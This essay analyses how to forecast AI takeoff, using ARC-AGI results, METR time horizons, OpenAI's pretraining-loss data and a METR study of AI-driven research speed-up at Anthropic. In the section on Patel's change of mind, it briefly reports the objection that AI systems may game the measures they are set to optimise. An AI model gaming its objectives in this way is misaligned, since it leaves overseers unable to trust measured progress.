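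ARC Prize now says that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change". But the foundation still presents the tests as a way to measure what AI lacks, and says they must advance as AI does.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about how people will look back on the period, not the result of a test for AGI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field's claims, called the score impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

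Chollet's criterion suggests that it would be better to forecast how well the best existing AI will do on the *next* ARC test on the day it comes out. A score of 50% would mean the designers were having trouble finding tasks that only people can do. A score near zero would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because designers choose tasks that current AI fails and may have searched a long time to find them.

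### How a milestone stops answering the question

Sometimes **a technical clause decides the answer**. The Atari game requirement does this in Anthony's question, and it can also distort a forecast about takeoff. Metaculus also asks how many months will separate weakly general AI from the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2025 the median of 332 forecasters was 32.8 months. Suppose an AI could pass all four tests in January 2026, but nobody has it play the game until January 2028, and superintelligence arrives in January 2029. The actual gap would be 36 months, but the official gap would be 12. The delay in testing would make takeoff look three times as fast. If superintelligence arrived before anyone ran the test, the official gap would be negative.

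Amodei's forecast shows how **developers can meet a target by an unexpected route**. AI's share of the code reaches 90% if programmers write a tenth as much as before and AI writes the rest, which is probably what most people imagined in March 2025. It also reaches 90% if programmers write as much as ever and AI adds nine times that amount. Anthropic's eightfold increase looks more like the second case, in which AI has added a great deal of new code of uncertain value rather than taken over existing work. If that extra code is nearly worthless, research hardly speeds up. We therefore can't infer from the percentage how quickly AI is improving itself.

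**People can also optimize for the test.** In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, 1,455 teams submitted more than 15,000 entries. The final puzzles are secret, so a team can't win by memorizing the answers, but it can train a program on similar puzzles, and the program needn't be able to do anything else. The rise from 24% to 91% in a year is therefore weaker evidence about AI's general ability to learn than Chollet intended the test to provide. Scores also rose quickly on other tests, however, so this isn't a reason to dismiss all such gains. Todd had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Companies work hard on mathematics as well, but their AI systems were also solving problems that no test-maker had written.

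Finally, **the two sides may never have disagreed about the result**. The first ARC-AGI test lasted about five years before an AI scored above 85%, the second less than two years, and the third less than six months. This speed-up wouldn't have distinguished Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's, even though it looks like support for a fast takeoff, because Yudkowsky had expected Christiano to forecast such a speed-up too by extending the trend. The intervals also shrank partly because more people and money went into each successive test.

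### Better questions and what they cost

Anthony's question requires an AI to pass all four tests, so one outdated test can keep it from resolving positively. The designer could **require only some of the tests**, such as any three of the four. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being passed by some date, the chance that all four are passed is 66%, and the chance that at least three are passed is 95%. But the designer would no longer control which test is missing, so an AI could qualify without passing the Turing test, which some people considered the only hard part. The tests are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since improvements in language models helped with the first three.

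Forecasters could predict when AI would reach scores of 10%, 50% and 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The time between those dates would measure the speed of progress, which a single date can't do. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar approach. In each of five areas, Cotra had named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

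More thresholds mean more results to check, and they all share the faults of the underlying scale. As of September, GPT-6 Astra had passed 50% but not 90% with the standard harness, and had passed both with the other harness. If the organisers changed the harness after the first threshold, the time between thresholds would reflect that change as well as the AI's progress. The scale also ends at 100%, where GPT-6.2 Astra and a far more capable AI would get the same score. Adding thresholds also doesn't make it clearer whether each one has been reached. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, Cotra decided the prediction was plainly wrong, but then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous.

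Amodei's forecast would be more informative about takeoff as part of a conditional question: if AI writes at least 90% of the code that Anthropic ships in some quarter, will the company's software progress double in speed within the following year? Even if they agreed about the 90%, people who see coding as the main obstacle to faster research would give a high probability, while people who think experiments are the main obstacle would give a low one.

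A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If ten questions have conditions that each have a 30% chance, only about three can be expected to be scored. The outcome must also be measurable, and here it depends on the progress multiplier, which nobody can yet measure well. Even a clear speed-up wouldn't prove that AI-written code caused it, because a company whose AI writes nearly all its code has probably bought more computing power too.

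Asking many such questions has at least become easier. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, but his list of open problems begins with whether they are equally good at conditional ones. If AI were used to fill in the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, which link such questions together, the results would depend on how well it handles conditional questions.

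People can also **write down in advance how they will update**, as Christiano did before the Olympiad. Suppose that before ARC-AGI-3 came out, a sceptic gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most office jobs by 2029, and an optimist gave 70%. They might have written that a score above 90% would move them to 12% and 75%. The gap would then grow from 60 points to 63, and everyone would know before the test that it couldn't settle their argument.

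This takes more thought than it seems, because they have to imagine the result in some detail. If they had written only "a high score", they could have argued afterwards about whether 62.7% and 99.9% from the same model counted. People may also predict their own reactions badly, since such answers changed a lot in the Forecasting Research Institute's project when participants had longer to think.

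The last option is to **name a judge to decide whether the spirit of the question has been met**. Disputes over Anthony's question already go to a vote of its author and two AI experts (Metaculus, 2023). The rules could also let this panel drop a test that has become obsolete, such as the Atari game. Ren and Khoja (2025) rely on a judge more directly in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They give an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 AI will be able to write a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and name the mathematician Daniel Litt to decide.

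When a judge resolves a question, forecasters have to predict that person's opinion as well as the state of AI. The Manifold market on weak AGI relied on the agreement of "industry experts", and one would-be trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Traders who read the rules carefully and bet on them, as the one who cited the Atari game did, also lose money if the judge waives a rule. If a question stays open until 2200, any judge named for it will have died by then.

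Forecasters can avoid choosing between written rules and a judge by running a question of each kind side by side. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* does this for a more demanding Metaculus question about general AI. The market's creator will decide whether the AI that resolves the Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI, and traders put the chance that it won't qualify at 76%. That figure is a direct estimate of the gap between the written criteria and what people wanted to know, though a rough one because the market had only seven traders.

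## Measured acceleration: task length and pretraining loss

A milestone gives only a date, so measuring acceleration requires a scale for comparing successive AI models. In 2021, Yudkowsky didn't know what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. Two candidates now have several years of data: the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and how well it predicts text it has never seen. Both graphs have become steeper, and people disagree about why.

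### Timing tasks on people

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI by how long its tasks take skilled people. METR has people attempt a set of software tasks and records their times. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. AI models then try the same tasks. They fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

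$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a human would need for the task, though the model may need only minutes, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly a forecast based on that trend went out of date. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's tasks, at about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 in case growth had sped up. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours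 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

Taken at face value, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 implies that the horizon was now doubling every two months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of 5.3 hours would mean a doubling time of two and a half years, and one of 66 hours would mean three weeks.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. METR has few very long tasks, so the results give little evidence of where the model starts to fail, and the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. The problem persists in METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

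### What could distort the trend

An error that makes every task's length wrong by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between different people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

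The horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it really does if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average programmer. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steadily improving AI would seem to speed up between three and 30 minutes. This can't explain the jump in early 2026, because the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

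*How to game the METR plot* makes a more basic criticism, that fitting a logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend if each new model solves one more task. Even if that is right, it would explain only why the trend is straight on a logarithmic scale. The line gets steeper only if models solve additional tasks at a faster rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change in four measures of AI's abilities, including METR's horizon. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described these three best, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

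Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once, in 2024. But several curves that keep bending upwards fitted the data nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to write a working program, without outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions.

### Predicting the next piece of code

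Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. To measure its *pretraining loss*, developers show it text that they kept out of the training data and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better predictions. The same quantity is known as log-perplexity.

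Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should adopt it as a common measure of progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post includes the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column converts them into the (geometric) average probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

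| Model or level | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data for METR. The analysis excluded a model that OpenAI was using only internally and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

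*Scaling laws*, the formulas that relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. In the usual formula, loss approaches a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the loss above that floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 0.50 and the share is 20%. Starting from a loss of 0.90, three tenfold increases would lower it by 0.08, then 0.064, then 0.051. To lower the loss from 0.90 by 0.156 within a year, a company would need about 160 times its starting computing power, or better data and algorithms with the same effect. To lower it by 0.022, the earlier yearly rate, the company would need less than twice its starting computing power.

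### A backlog, a plateau or a real speed-up

The unusual improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 may have been a one-time event. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that had been available for some time. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw calls the one-time explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for not including it.

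The invented example shows that a backlog could be large enough. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and software together improve ninefold in a normal year, so two years' worth is 81-fold. If a company applied all of it at once, loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.76, although research had never sped up. (The match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, since the floor and the 20% are made up.)

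Progress was also uneven during the slow period before 2026. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart. At the slow line's rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The slow line therefore averages a fast start and a long plateau. Progress in 2026 was seven times as fast as that average, but at most about twice as fast as the fast start.

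Part of the plateau may not be real. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. If the new method divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.82 would then not show on the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the acceleration.

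Newer models may also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public datasets and model designs from different years in small experiments. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They couldn't compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. The same problem affects OpenAI's graph, although nobody outside the company knows by how much.

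Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would leave out a large part of recent progress. After pretraining, companies use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for things like solving problems correctly. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, the difference corresponds to a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

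### The speed-up at Anthropic

None of these graphs shows whether AI caused the acceleration. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

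The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. One reader, dprkay (2026), redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

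nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), questions whether AI's help is needed to explain the speed-up. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI were speeding up research more and more, one might expect the leading company's pace to double twice and reach four times the original. Instead, each company's pace doubled once. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's bend is the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

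OpenAI's loss data show another bend in 2026. But this one is in pretraining, so it could be a separate one-time gain. A series of such gains, each in a different part of AI development, would be hard to distinguish from self-improvement while it lasted.

### What the two views had predicted

Christiano had said he would be surprised if any idea in a crowded field soon proved to be worth a fourfold increase in computing power, and few fields have had more money and researchers than pretraining. The fall in loss in 2026 counts against his view if one idea caused it, but not if it came from two years of small improvements that reached the models together. AI companies could say which it was, but the answer would be valuable to their competitors.

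The twofold speed-up at Anthropic fits Christiano's expectation that AI will help a little with research before it helps a lot. It is hardly evidence against Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. His example was Fermi's nuclear pile, which had an almost-working predecessor "one hour earlier". He doubted that a smooth rise in technology leads to a smooth rise in abilities, and from there to a smooth rise in effects on the world.

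When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky said that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". This is a fair criticism of loss as a measure of takeoff. The probability assigned to the right token rose only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody had a formula for predicting that this ability would emerge at 47% rather than 45% or 55%, and reinforcement learning also contributed to it.

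Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 could allow a better test, since loss hadn't reached it when the post appeared. But "transformative capabilities" is too vague to pass Howard's clarity test. Forecasters could instead list specific tasks that AI can't do now and predict the loss of the first model to do each one. If their predictions were accurate, Yudkowsky's criticism would be much weaker.

### Patel's change of mind

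In Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster announced a large change of view. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. By November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. (Two weeks later, Erdil still gave 2040 as his median for full automation.)

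The loss data can't have caused this change, because OpenAI published them nine days later. Patel cites METR's finding at Anthropic and one figure each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of AI coding help a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February.

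Progress in mathematics mattered most. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from a high-school contest. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking profound new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company may only need to know that a new training method works. AI that can try thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

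*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve without gaming them. Patel replied that loss on unseen text is such a measure. That is a good answer for pretraining, but it doesn't cover the gains between GPT-4o and o3. For those gains, Patel suggested other tests, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

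Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, hadn't noticed anything like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that it only needs to be good at AI research to improve quickly at the rest. Patel expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so this implies a pace six times the recent average, compared with the twofold speed-up METR found.

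Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks evidence like this is stronger support for AI research being automated early than for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Davidson considers three links: how much more research labour better AI supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much that effort improves AI. METR's report greatly strengthened the first link in Davidson's view, and strengthened the second less. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power rules out a severe compute bottleneck today, but one could still appear later.

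The third link corresponds to r, the returns exponent. Davidson argues that if AI's help didn't cause the speed-up, then research must have been producing more than people thought, which is evidence for higher returns. nostalgebraist's explanation would therefore weaken the first link but strengthen the third. Overall, Davidson concluded that it "still could go either way".

### Data that would tell a step from sustained acceleration

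New OpenAI models will provide some of the answer. Suppose that loss is now 0.76 and consider three simple continuations:

| What happens next | Loss in 6 months | Loss in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The gain was a single step, and loss returns to its 2022–2025 slope | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| The rate of fall doubles every year | 0.67 | 0.53 |

After six months, forecasters could easily tell a single step from a steady or accelerating fall. The steady and accelerating falls would still differ by less than 0.02, which a small test sample might not reveal, so telling them apart would take about a year of new models. Forecasters would also have to decide whether to draw the line through every release or only through the best model at each date. The two lines look different because GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as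 well as the much later GPT-5.5.

A steady fall in loss also doesn't imply steady progress in research. With the floor of 0.50 assumed earlier, lowering the loss by 0.156 takes 160 times the effective computing power when it starts at 0.90, but about 13,000 times when it starts at 0.76. A straight line on OpenAI's graph would then mean that research was accelerating enormously, and research could still be progressing at its old speed if the curve flattened out. Converting loss into research progress requires knowing the floor, which is unknown.

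Figures for how much less computing power each new training method needs to reach the same loss would be more informative. Companies would have to state the scale at which they measured this, because some improvements help only large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the gain is measured only on large runs, part of it comes from having more computing power, which would stop growing in a software-only explosion. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the figures.

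Results from several companies would help identify the cause of any speedup too. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, and it also falls over time. The dates of any bends in the companies' curves can be compared directly, but the loss levels can't, because the companies use different data and tokens. If progress sped up at each company only when it fixed its own problems, the bends should come at different times and not recur. If AI's help is the main cause, companies with similar AI systems should keep speeding up.

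Pachocki's proposal could make the test harder to interpret. He wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. If they do, the agreement will flatten the curve, and anyone who forecast a single step will appear to be right. Companies would also have a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

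They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, takeoff could begin while the loss curve is flat.
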